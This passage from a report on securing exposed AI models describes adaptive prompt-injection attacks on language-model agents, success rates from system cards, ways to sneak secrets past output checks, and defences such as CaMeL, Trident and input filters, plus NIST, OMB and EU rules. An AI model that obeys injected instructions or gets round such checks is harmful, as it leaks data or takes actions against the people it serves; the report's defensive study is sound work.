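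### Attackers who adapt

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. An attacker who learns from failures breaks that assumption. If the first email has a 0.1% chance of working and each failure teaches the attacker enough to raise the next email's chance by 0.1 percentage points, the hundredth email has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one success in 100 emails is then over 99%, compared with about 10% if the attacker learned nothing. A test of 300 unrelated attempts, each with a 0.1% chance, would produce no successes 74% of the time and would not measure the effect of learning.

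Nasr and colleagues used adapted attacks to beat most of 12 published defences over 90% of the time. Their four methods all repeat the same steps: propose some attacks, score the results, and use the best attacks to propose better ones. Three of the methods were automatic, and used gradients, reinforcement learning (training an attacking model by rewarding its successes) or an evolutionary search. The fourth was an online contest with over 500 participants.

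Two defences that add emphasis or markings to the prompt let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but the adaptive search beat both over 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the search raised the attack success rate from 2% to 96%. On a selected subset of the tests, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case.

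An outsider's chance of success against a particular company may be much lower, because the researchers set no tight limit on computing power, sometimes gave the attacker a detector's confidence scores, and tested each defence separately. The human result also pools the efforts of hundreds of people. But the study is strong evidence that withstanding a fixed list of known attacks reveals little about resistance to new ones. Image classifiers had the same problem years earlier, when *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) described attacks that got around seven of nine defences just accepted at a leading conference.

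The insurer should therefore let its testers change tactics after each failure, and report how the success rate grew with the number of attempts. If all the successes came on the last day, more testing would probably have produced more of them.

### What developers report about repeated attempts

Some developers now publish results of this kind in system cards, documents that describe their tests of a new model. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic. The table collects the figures reported by The Decoder in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, by VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and by Digital Applied (2026) for coding with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Gray Swan is a security firm that runs its own benchmark.

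| Model | Attack setting and safeguards | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, without safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, without safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
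| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent in Anthropic's own software | 129 scenarios | 0% |

A model's exposure can depend more on the setting than on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting but usually failed within 200 attempts in another. VentureBeat found a similar spread for Opus 4.8. Attackers hijacked its browser agent 31% of the time without Anthropic's safeguards.

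The Opus 4.5 figures also show that repeated attempts are not independent. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in 10 attempts and 99% of the time in 100. The measured rates were 34% and 63%. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, so extra attempts help less than they would if attempts were independent. An organisation can't tell from an average which kind of scenario its own deployment resembles.

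Auditors also have to check what a percentage measures. In a browser test by Anthropic, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment, and 8.0% of all attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded without safeguards, or 1.4% with the newest ones. The 63% in the table is the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, so comparing it with the 1.4% doesn't show that the browser test was 45 times easier to pass.

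Opus 5 had no failures in 129 scenarios, which is a good result and a big improvement on Opus 4.8's browser agent. But its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers do.

Newer models are already available, so a buyer should look up the figures for the exact version it will use. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November card, which again has a section on prompt injection in agents.

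OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a section on prompt injection. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported that the related GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. Higher scores are better, but a buyer can't tell from a single score how likely an attacker with 100 attempts is to succeed. High scores on standard tests are also becoming less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used tests, and describes a model the company trained to find new attacks.

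### Why a provider's test doesn't cover the customer's system

A provider tests its model with its own instructions, tools and safeguards, but a customer changes most of these. The insurer's staff assistant reads mailboxes that no provider has seen, and its answers appear in software that may load images. The provider can't know whether a planted email could get the assistant to access customers' bank details, because that depends on the permissions the insurer has given it.

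The same model can also behave differently in the provider's own product. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions on claude.ai, its chat service, than through direct access without them. Safeguards also helped against injection in the browser, where Anthropic's cut successful attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. A company that builds its own browser agent on the same model may not get those safeguards.

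An executive at the security company CrowdStrike told VentureBeat that buyers are now responsible for managing this exposure. CrowdStrike sells products that help them do it, but the claim seems right. A provider's figures are still useful for choosing between models, and a bad figure from a setting like the buyer's may be reason enough to reject a model.

### Deciding on release

The insurer should decide which results would stop the release before it sees any, because a team with a deadline will be tempted to explain a failure away. For the staff assistant, it could decide to stop the release if a single email gets customer data out of the company. An attacker can easily repeat such an email, so a low success rate would offer little protection.

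The insurer may be able to tolerate some successful manipulation of the damage estimator. Suppose testers got an inflated price on 5 of the 40 staged claims, or 12.5%. With so few claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 27%. If 200 dishonest customers a year tried this and each success cost £300, the insurer would lose about £7,500 a year, with a range of roughly £2,500 to £16,000. It might well release the model and monitor the losses.

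The person who signs the approval should be the one whose budget would bear those losses, rather than the one who promised a launch date. The approval should record untested paths as unknown, not safe. It should also list the safeguards that the audit result depends on and the changes that would cancel the approval.

### Changes that call for a new audit

| Change | Example at the insurer | What to repeat |
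|---|---|---|
| New data source | The assistant starts to read voicemail transcripts | The map, and tests of the new path |
| New tool | The assistant can book repairs | Tests of every path to the assistant |
| New permission | The assistant can read payment records | Tests of every path, with those records as the target |
| New user group | Brokers get access to the assistant | Direct prompt injection, and access to other customers' data |
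| New model version | The provider replaces the language model | All the tests |
| Retraining | The email sorter learns from last month's corrections | Stored attacks, and a check of the new training data |

When a model gains a new tool or permission, auditors should test every path, because an email that could previously only distort an answer might now trigger an action. A change to the filters or instructions should also count as a new version.

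Some organisations retrain their models every month or even every hour, which is too often to repeat a full audit each time. The insurer could instead store every attack that has worked, along with the simple tricks, and have software run them on each retrained model before it goes live. The software would automatically block any model that failed. Passing would show only that the stored attacks don't work, so the email sorter would also need a full audit from time to time, and sooner if researchers publish a new kind of attack on similar systems.

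### Internal or external auditors?

Internal auditors know the system, already have access to it, and can test a small change the same afternoon. Nasr and colleagues note that the people who propose a defence are often in the best position to find its weaknesses. But they also share the assumptions behind it. Engineers who think of a mailbox as internal may never test it with an email from a stranger. They may also find it awkward to delay a colleague's project.

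Outsiders are better placed to notice what insiders take for granted. GAO, an outside auditor, got ID.me's models onto the US tax authority's inventory, and outside researchers found EchoLeak. A large group can also try more ideas than a small team, which probably helps explain why the contest participants together beat every defence. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest bug bounties, in which a company pays strangers for the flaws they report. Bounties suit the insurer's public chatbot better than its staff assistant, because the insurer can't open the assistant's mailboxes to strangers.

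External audits cost more, and a firm that gets two weeks and no documentation may spend most of that time working out what the system does. The firm may also want to please its client, or to find enough problems to sell further work. The insurer can reduce both difficulties by handing over the map and the version record on the first day, and by having the firm report to the manager who decides on release rather than to the project team.

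It probably makes sense for most organisations to use internal testers for routine changes and hire outsiders where a single successful attack would be very damaging. The insurer might hire a firm to test the staff assistant before its first release and after it gains any major new permission. An employee with a spreadsheet could complete the audit of the staffing forecast in a morning.

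## What can be done about an exposed model?

To profit from manipulating a model, an outsider has to get data to it, steer its output and rely on a system or person to act on the result. An organisation can intervene at each stage, usually without changing the model. The table lists seven measures, starting with those closest to the outsider.

| Measure | Attacks it hinders most | Cost to users | How it fails |
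|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the input | Every attack through that input | The model loses information it may need | The same data arrives by another path |
| Identify the sender | Evasion and extraction by strangers | Signing up takes effort, and some people give up | Attackers steal an identity, or a known sender passes on a stranger's text |
| Limit queries | Extraction, and evasion by trial and error | Heavy users reach the limit | Attackers open more accounts, practise elsewhere or need only one try |
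| Narrow the input format | Prompt injection | People can't explain unusual cases | A permitted value can still be false |
| Restrict feedback | Extraction, membership inference, and evasion by trial and error | Customers get less explanation | A payment or a refusal still reveals the answer |
| Check the output | Evasion and prompt injection | Delays, and some correct outputs blocked | The rule misses a case, or the reviewer approves without reading |
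| Reduce permissions | Prompt injection against agents | Staff do more steps themselves | The remaining permissions are enough to do harm |

### Inputs, queries and feedback

Removing an input is the most thorough measure, but the model presumably uses it for something. For a predictive model, the insurer can measure the loss by retraining without the input and comparing accuracy on old cases. If the fraud scorer does almost as well without customers' descriptions of their accidents, the insurer loses little accuracy by removing them. The staff assistant, however, would be useless without access to mailboxes.

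Even a strict query limit can leave much of the gain from manipulation in place. Suppose the damage estimator's prices for one dent are normally distributed across photos, with a standard deviation of £100. A customer who tries 10 photos and submits the one with the highest price gains £154 on average. Cutting the limit to three photos reduces the gain only to £85. If the insurer instead hides the price until the customer has submitted a photo, the gain falls to zero, at least until customers learn from past payments which angles do best. However, hiding the price also prevents honest customers from noticing when a blurred photo has produced an absurd price.

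Replacing free text with fixed choices prevents users from writing instructions to the model. For example, the insurer could replace the chatbot's text box with a menu, or the description on the claim form with tick boxes. Customers could still tick false answers, and those with unusual problems would have to telephone.

### Checking outputs and reducing permissions

A rule enforced in ordinary code is harder to get around than one the model is told to follow. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The set-up that held used code to check the model's answers before users received them, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But such a check recognises only the forms of a secret that its programmer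 thought of. nccdavid warns that an attacker may get the model to spell a censored secret one letter at a time or put it in a standard encoding.

A rule is therefore safer if it lists what is allowed rather than what is forbidden. The insurer's payment system could accept only payments of up to £5,000 to accounts already on file. The rule also has to count earlier payments. *Trident* (2026), which presents a secure design for agents, points out that several payments can each stay within a cap but together exceed it.

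People can judge cases that no rule covers, but they may approve requests out of habit. Microsoft recommends requiring confirmation for high-risk actions, and says the trade-offs of such controls include slower performance and the work of reviewing.

According to nccdavid, a language model shouldn't have access to anything an attacker shouldn't have, especially if it reads untrusted data. Willison (2026) discusses 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection but still advises against any production system where a successful attempt could cause irreversible damage. The insurer could follow this advice by not letting its assistant delete emails, only move them to a folder from which staff can restore them.

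### Raff and colleagues' design measures

Raff and colleagues recommend several measures that make attacks less likely to succeed without the expense of a robust model.

Organisations can defend against poisoning by signing their training data. When someone labels an example, software computes a digital signature for the example and its label together. If anyone later changes either, the signature no longer matches. An attacker then has to act before the data is signed, by getting into the labelling process or by creating material that misleads the model even with a correct label. Both attacks affect only new data, so the organisation can go back to an older version. Signing does little for the insurer's email sorter, because a stranger's malicious email would also get a valid signature.

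Against evasion, Raff and colleagues suggest barriers to access, such as a credit-card check or a cryptographic key, that are riskier or harder to get past than the model is to attack. They also suggest hand-written rules that don't depend on the model. For example, the insurer could make no automatic payments on claims in the first month of a policy, whatever the fraud score. They argue that people can work out whether such a rule would be easy to get round, which is harder to do with a model.

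Regular retraining can limit how long an attack works, because an input that fooled the old model may not fool the new one. The benefit is uncertain, since attacks often carry over from one model to the next, and retraining on recent material from outsiders risks poisoning the model.

Finally, they recommend random audits in any situation. Experts carefully work out the right answers for a random sample of the model's predictions, and the results give an upper limit on the share of inputs that are attacks. If the insurer audits 300 of its 20,000 claims a year and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that the share is below about 1%, or 200 claims. The cost model can then use this limit instead of a guess. The limit holds only if the experts recognise every attack in the sample, and a well-prepared false claim may fool them too.

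Audits can also look at who is querying the model. Raff and colleagues give the example of a translation customer who seems to live in France but queries many language pairs that don't include French. The customer could be copying the service, so the operator might investigate.

### Eight case studies and two reasons for a robust model

Raff and colleagues then consider how these measures would have worked in eight published cases.

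| Case | What happened | Suggested remedy | Robust model worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Researchers extracted text from the product's list of trusted software and added it to malware | A robust model, since little else would work | Yes, because users have the product |
| Face-recognition leak | A badly configured server let anyone obtain training data and code | An offline archive, a marked working copy of the data, and answers limited to "match" or "no match" | Yes, in case someone took the data |
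| Machine translation | Researchers copied a service for one pair of languages | None, because copying the whole service would cost too much | No |
| Patch on a hat | A printed pattern prevented face recognition | A changing threshold, cropping, or a person who checks the image | No |
| Proofpoint | Researchers used leaked scores to copy a spam filter | None, because other parts of the filter still worked | No |
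| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters used deepfakes to pass a face check | Fingerprints, or registration in person and a cryptographic key | No |
| Bing and Google | Google presented evidence in 2011 that Bing copied its search results | None, because Google's market share hardly changed | No |
| Voice check | A sound played during speech made a system accept the wrong speaker | Accepting calls only from registered devices | No |

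They conclude that robust models are most useful when white-box attacks are practical, which happens after a theft of data or when a company ships the model to users who can take it apart. In both cases, attackers can practise without sending the company any queries, so limits on access and feedback no longer help.

The table can't show how often a company needs a robust model, because most of its cases come from one public list and none involves prompt injection. The "none" for Proofpoint seems generous, given how easily customers could have stopped the leak. But the tax office is a good example of the paper's main argument, because a cryptographic key issued in person would have stopped the fraud more reliably than a better face-recognition model.

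### Adversarial training

The usual way to make a model robust is adversarial training, which means training it on attacked inputs with their correct labels. For each training example $x$ with label $y$, software searches for the change $r$ that increases the model's error $L$ the most, up to a maximum size $\epsilon$. It then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert r\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(h_\theta(x+r),\,y\big)\right]$$

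Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because of its inner search. If the search takes 10 steps, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary training step, training takes about 11 times as much computation overall. *Generalist++* (2025) notes that this still limits adversarial training on large datasets, and its own large-scale experiments use three search steps instead of 10.

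Adversarial training also reduces accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On average, the adversarially trained models were 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on normal images, depending on the test. In about half of the comparisons, the two models were only similar in design. In all 30 comparisons on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the two models had the same design, and the average loss was 8.5 points.

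Even robust models can be manipulated. The most robust ImageNet model in the comparison classified 78.80% of normal images correctly, but only 62.12% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 parts in 255. The attack therefore succeeded on about a fifth of the images the model would otherwise have got right. The newest model in Bunzel's data dates from 2024. Later work has eased the trade-off between accuracy and robustness but hasn't removed it. *Generalist++* raised one ImageNet model's normal accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% while making it slightly more robust. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a better balance than nine earlier methods on a collection of small images.

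The loss of accuracy can be much smaller for text classifiers. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), researchers trained spam classifiers against a strong automated attack. In all 16 runs, this cut the attack's success rate to 10% or less and kept normal accuracy within 2 points of its starting value. When they trained on a weaker attack that used random tokens, no classifier reached that target.

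The choice of training attacks therefore matters. Training the damage estimator to resist tiny changes in colour wouldn't stop a customer from photographing a dent from an angle that favours their claim. The insurer would probably gain more from training it on photos of each dent from many angles, all labelled with the true repair cost.

Language-model agents have a similar problem. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers retrained two copies of a small model, each on the successful attacks found by a different automated tool. The copy trained on 7,132 attacks was easier to hijack than the copy trained on 4,282. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked the first in 19 of 40 tasks and the second in 11. That difference could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers think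 the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks.

They then rewarded the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trained the agent to check whether each action served the user's request. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the resulting agents, and one of these agents completed 65% of normal tasks, up from 62% before. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 hardest tasks.

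### CaMeL: planning before reading

Agent developers can also design the system so that a hijacked model can do little. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a range of defences, from marking untrusted text to isolating it from whatever plans the agent's actions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in 2025, is a leading example of isolation. Suppose an employee asks the insurer's assistant to find a customer's new phone number in her latest email and add it to her file. Following the description in *Trident*, CaMeL would handle this as follows:

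1. A privileged model reads the employee's request, but not the email, and writes a short program: find the latest email from this customer, extract a phone number, save it in her file.
2. Ordinary software runs the program.
3. When the program needs the phone number, a separate, quarantined model reads the email and returns the number.
4. The software keeps track of which values came from untrusted data.
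5. Before each action, it checks a policy on where such values may go. If the policy forbids the action, the run ends.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the program won't do it, because it has no such step and the email can't add one. The attacker can still supply a false phone number. Whether an unverified number may go into the file depends on the policy, and a strict policy would block this task even when the email is genuine.

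*Trident* tests CaMeL and some alternatives on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 office and banking tasks, and on ReplanInject, its own set of 45 tasks. In nearly all the ReplanInject tasks, part of the plan depends on content the agent reads, such as when a user asks it to deal with whatever a caterer's email requests. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1.

| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded |
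|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 9.8% | 0% |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 50.5% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident | 68.0% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. On ReplanInject it completed only 7.4% of tasks even without an attack. In its 1,215 ReplanInject runs with this model, the policy blocked a harmless action in 574, and the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed in another 377. A competitor made these measurements on tasks that suit its own design, though it used CaMeL's public code and the AgentDojo policies written by CaMeL's developers. A design that plans before reading would probably work much better for the phone-number request than for "deal with this morning's emails".

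### Designs that let some information through

FIDES labels data by how trustworthy it is and hides untrusted values from the planning model. Without human help it completed even fewer tasks than CaMeL, so a released version lets users approve actions that the policy would block. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, an agent that takes the policy into account when planning. The paper reports no successful attacks, assuming that a person would stop any harmful action.

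*Twin Agent* (2026) gives the acting agent short hints about untrusted content and screens each hint for injections. It calls this design "secure-by-design", but its security still depends on the assumption that no short injection can both pass the screening and steer the agent.

Trident divides the work among three models: one plans without reading untrusted text, one reads that text but has no permissions, and one writes the policies from trusted information only. The planner can send the reading model questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether an email contains an invoice. Software counts how many bits of information these answers carry and can stop when the total reaches a limit. If at most $\beta$ bits can pass from untrusted data through answers and $\sigma$ bits through signals such as failed queries, an attacker can choose among at most $2^{\beta+\sigma}$ courses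 of action.

That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because even 24 bits allow about 17 million courses of action, and typical ReplanInject runs used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals. The researchers set the limits too high to have any effect in the main tests, and attribute the results to the policies, human review and hiding the text.

The success rates in the table for Trident and for FIDES with approvals assume that the user approves everything. If the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no ReplanInject attack on either design would succeed. Real users fall in between. Trident asked for approval about once per task, and only 6% to 9% of its requests during attacks showed the attacker's action. In normal work, where most emails are honest, the share would be far smaller, so employees could easily get into the habit of clicking "approve". Trident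 also costs $0.10 to $0.24 per ReplanInject run, compared with at most $0.045 for an undefended agent.

In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* warned that nobody yet knew whether defences of this kind, including CaMeL, would hold against strong, adaptive attackers. *Trident* has since tested adaptive attacks on its own design. The best one succeeded 10% of the time when the user approved every request, and each success involved a request that showed the attacker's action. But *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found another type of injection that succeeded up to 50% of the time against agent defences that stopped almost all the usual ones.

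### Input filters

A filter blocks incoming text that looks like a prompt injection. Adding a filter is much easier than redesigning the system, but the agent can still base its plan on whatever the filter lets through.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on pairs of web pages that were identical except for an injection in one of them, usually copied from a real website. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. A small model the researchers trained for this task wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.4%, depending on the page's format. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general models.

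Even a 1.35% false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false when attacks are rare. At its best, the small filter caught about 98% of injections. If 10 out of 10,000 pages contained an injection, it would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 135 clean pages, so about 93% of its alarms would be false. Staff checking those alarms might soon stop looking carefully.

A separate filter is still useful because models often follow injections that they can detect. In about three quarters of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged the page when asked only to classify it. Safeguards outside the model can also help a lot in commercial products. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8's browser agent from about 31% to 0.5% per attempt. Anthropic says that even a 1% success rate "represents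 meaningful risk".

The main weakness of filters is that attackers can rewrite their injections. Chen and colleagues let an automated attacker revise each injection up to 64 times against seven agents without the filter. Success rates rose from 0.5–4% to 31–95%. A filter would make this harder, but it is also a model, and the attacker can revise the text until both the filter and the agent fail. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study in which adaptive attacks beat each of eight published defences against indirect injection more than half the time.

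Filters therefore suit agents whose mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse, while isolation suits agents that can move money or release private data. An organisation can also use both, since a filter in front of CaMeL's quarantined model might stop some of the false values that CaMeL lets through.

### Do outside controls only move the problem?

A sceptic could object that none of this fixes the model. An attacker who can't fool the fraud scorer may try to fool the clerk who reviews its decisions, and one who can't change CaMeL's program can still supply a false value. Some evidence supports this objection. When the tax office used a face check to protect its payments, fraudsters attacked the check. Every successful ReplanInject attack on Trident involved a request that a person should have rejected.

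How much a safeguard helps depends on what the attacker has to defeat next. A second model that guards the first has the same kind of weakness, so it helps only if the two models fail on different inputs. If a person is the last check, safety depends on how many requests they see and how clearly each one shows what will happen. If an insurer follows a fixed rule of paying only accounts already on file, a persuasive email no longer works, and the attacker has to change the file. That usually means breaking in or deceiving an employee, and the insurer can protect and monitor a file much more easily than it can predict how a language model will respond to a sentence.

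The objection is strongest for harm that involves no action by the model. *Trident* acknowledges that it can't stop a misleading summary. Permissions and payment rules don't help if an employee believes a false statement about a customer and acts on it elsewhere.

### Which measures take a model off the exposed list?

| Effect | Measures |
|---|---|
| The model is no longer exposed | Removing every attacker-controlled input, or preventing outsiders from writing to it, in training as well as in use |
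| The model is exposed but harder to manipulate | Identity checks, query limits, less feedback, narrower formats, filters, adversarial training, retraining |
| Manipulating the model does less harm | Output checks, human approval, fewer permissions |

A narrower format belongs in the first row if every permitted value is harmless even when an attacker chooses it. Signed training data belongs there only if outsiders had no influence on the data before someone signed it. Random audits are not in the table because they measure attacks rather than stop them, although they can show whether the other measures work.

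The measures in the second row can make a model impractical to manipulate, but the organisation should keep it on the exposed list because an attack can come to require fewer resources. The measures in the third row don't change the model's status. An assistant that can only draft replies is as easy to steer as one that can send them, and the danger returns as soon as someone restores its permission to send.

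CaMeL splits one exposed model into two, a quarantined model and a privileged model. The quarantined model stays on the list of exposed models because it reads strangers' emails, but it can't take any action. The privileged model comes off the list as long as employees write their own requests. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a request, the privileged model reads the customer's text and is exposed again.

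## What do standards and laws require?

The seven documents below are the main US, EU and British standards and rules on AI security. None requires an organisation to find out which of its models outsiders can reach. The binding ones mostly base an organisation's duties on what it uses a model for. The UK's code of practice and a European standard based on it come closest to covering which models outsiders can reach, but both are voluntary.

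### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of security outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of software. The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies these outcomes to AI. It gives advice under three headings: "Secure" for protecting AI systems, "Defend" for using AI in cyber defence, and "Thwart" for resisting attackers who use AI. Each piece of advice has a priority from 1 (highest) to 3. The table shows the items most relevant to exposure, with their "Secure" advice.

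| Item | Outcome | Advice for securing AI systems | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.AM-02 | An up-to-date inventory of the organisation's software, services and systems | Follow standard practice, though AI inside purchased systems can be hard to identify | 2 |
| ID.AM-03 | Maps of "internal and external network data flows" | Separate traffic from staff, ordinary software, AI tools and outsiders | 1 |
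| ID.AM-07 | Inventories of data and its metadata | Track where training data came from, with more care for external sources | 1 |
| ID.RA-01 | "Vulnerabilities in assets are identified, validated, and recorded" | Include new kinds of flaw, such as "adversarial input" | 1 |
| ID.RA-04 | A record of how likely and how harmful each threat is | Consider adversarial input, data leakage and poisoning, among others | 1 |
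| ID.RA-07 | Management of changes and exceptions | Expect to test, because the effects of a change may be impossible to predict | 2 |

The most useful advice on inventories is under a different heading, "Defend", where Megas and colleagues write that "inventories should include AI models, APIs, keys, agents, data", along with their integrations and permissions. They also recommend mapping the paths of live requests and training data. Read literally, both recommendations cover a filter that blocks phishing emails but not the insurer's staff assistant, because they are under "Defend". An organisation would do better to apply them to every model.

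The four traffic groups could also hide an exposed model. A stranger's email arrives as outside traffic, but when the staff assistant fetches it from a mailbox, the transfer counts as traffic from an internal AI tool. A map of the network would show both transfers, but not that a stranger wrote the text in the second.

The profile is still a draft. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller public draft later in the year. It had not done so by 28 April, when it held a working session on the profile. The session's slides, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), list four options for the priorities, including removing them. NIST was also reconsidering the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which makes up most of the inventory item's entry under "Secure".

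### The control overlays and the attack taxonomy

NIST also maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies have to use and other organisations can adopt. An overlay adapts a selection of these controls to one kind of system. NIST is planning overlays for five uses of AI: language-model assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. Organisations can use "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as they like.

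NIST has renamed its "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" project, which makes it harder to find. In September 2026, President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST therefore changed the project's name on 20 October, and the project page is now *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. Older documents keep their old titles.

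In January, NIST (2026) published an outline of the overlay for predictive models, with two example uses. One predicts equipment failures from an organisation's own data, and the other screens CVs, which NIST describes as "public-facing input data". The examples differ in who writes the input, which is close to a difference in how exposed the models are to outsiders. The CV model also learns from later interviews and hires, so applicants can influence its training too.

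Under the outline, organisations would scan for vulnerabilities when they deploy a system and after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline. Developers would keep their threat model up to date from development to deployment. They would also set quality metrics, which can include resilience to known attacks, and would be expected not to deploy a model that failed them.

Some of the controls don't suit an exposed model very well. NIST proposes to include one called "Restrict Inputs to Trusted Sources and Approved Formats". An employer can insist on a format for CVs, but it can't accept applications only from people it trusts. NIST also suggests checking incoming data for commands, much as software detects SQL injection. That could protect the ordinary software around a predictive model, but in the overlay for language models it would be open to David C's objection that prompt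 injection has no equivalent of the SQL fix.

NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June 2026). In October, the project page still listed only the outline and a concept paper from August 2025.

NIST's attack taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025, defines terms and classifies attacks and defences. It doesn't require anyone to list or test models, but it gives other standards a common vocabulary. For example, the overlay outline uses the taxonomy's codes to link threat modelling to data poisoning, evasion and supply-chain attacks. On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), with comments due by 18 December. According to NIST's announcement, the new edition focuses on attacks on agents.

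### Inventory rules for US federal agencies

The law requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the details in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*. The list must include AI embedded in other software and AI from suppliers. The Defense Department and intelligence agencies don't have to submit one, and the rules don't apply to private companies.

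Agencies may have to describe each use's purpose, benefits, outputs, supplier and training data, and say whether it involves personal data. OMB provides no field for recording who can supply the live inputs. An agency could complete every field for a model that screens CVs without recording that outsiders write the CVs, although a reader would probably guess this.

OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses of AI collectively, because it considers it impracticable to list every commercial product individually. These uses include sorting incoming email, summarising long reports, drafting documents, searching the agency's own information and running security controls. An agency could therefore leave a mail filter, an email sorter and a staff assistant out of its individual entries, even though outsiders write much of the text these tools process. Collective reporting makes sense for counting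 uses of AI, but it removes detail about some of the models that outsiders can reach most easily.

OMB's April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI. According to a summary by the consultancy ML Strategies, this category includes AI whose output is the basis for decisions about credit, insurance or employment. Agencies must test such systems before deployment and assess their impact, and had until 3 April 2026 to comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after a written risk assessment.

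The inventory's question about testing applies only to high-impact uses that are fully deployed, and the answer is multiple choice. A reader can learn that an agency tested a model, but not whether anyone tried to manipulate it.

These duties depend little on a model's exposure to outsiders, as CV screening shows. NIST chose it as the example of a model with public-facing input. But in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports evaluating applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency that follows this advice could use a CV screener without the extra risk management, regardless of who writes its inputs.

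### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act binds companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU. Article 15 covers only "high-risk" systems. These are mainly systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and safety components of products such as machinery. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must comply with Article 15. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model is also a provider.

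Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised people to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but it probably counts as an input designed to cause mistakes.

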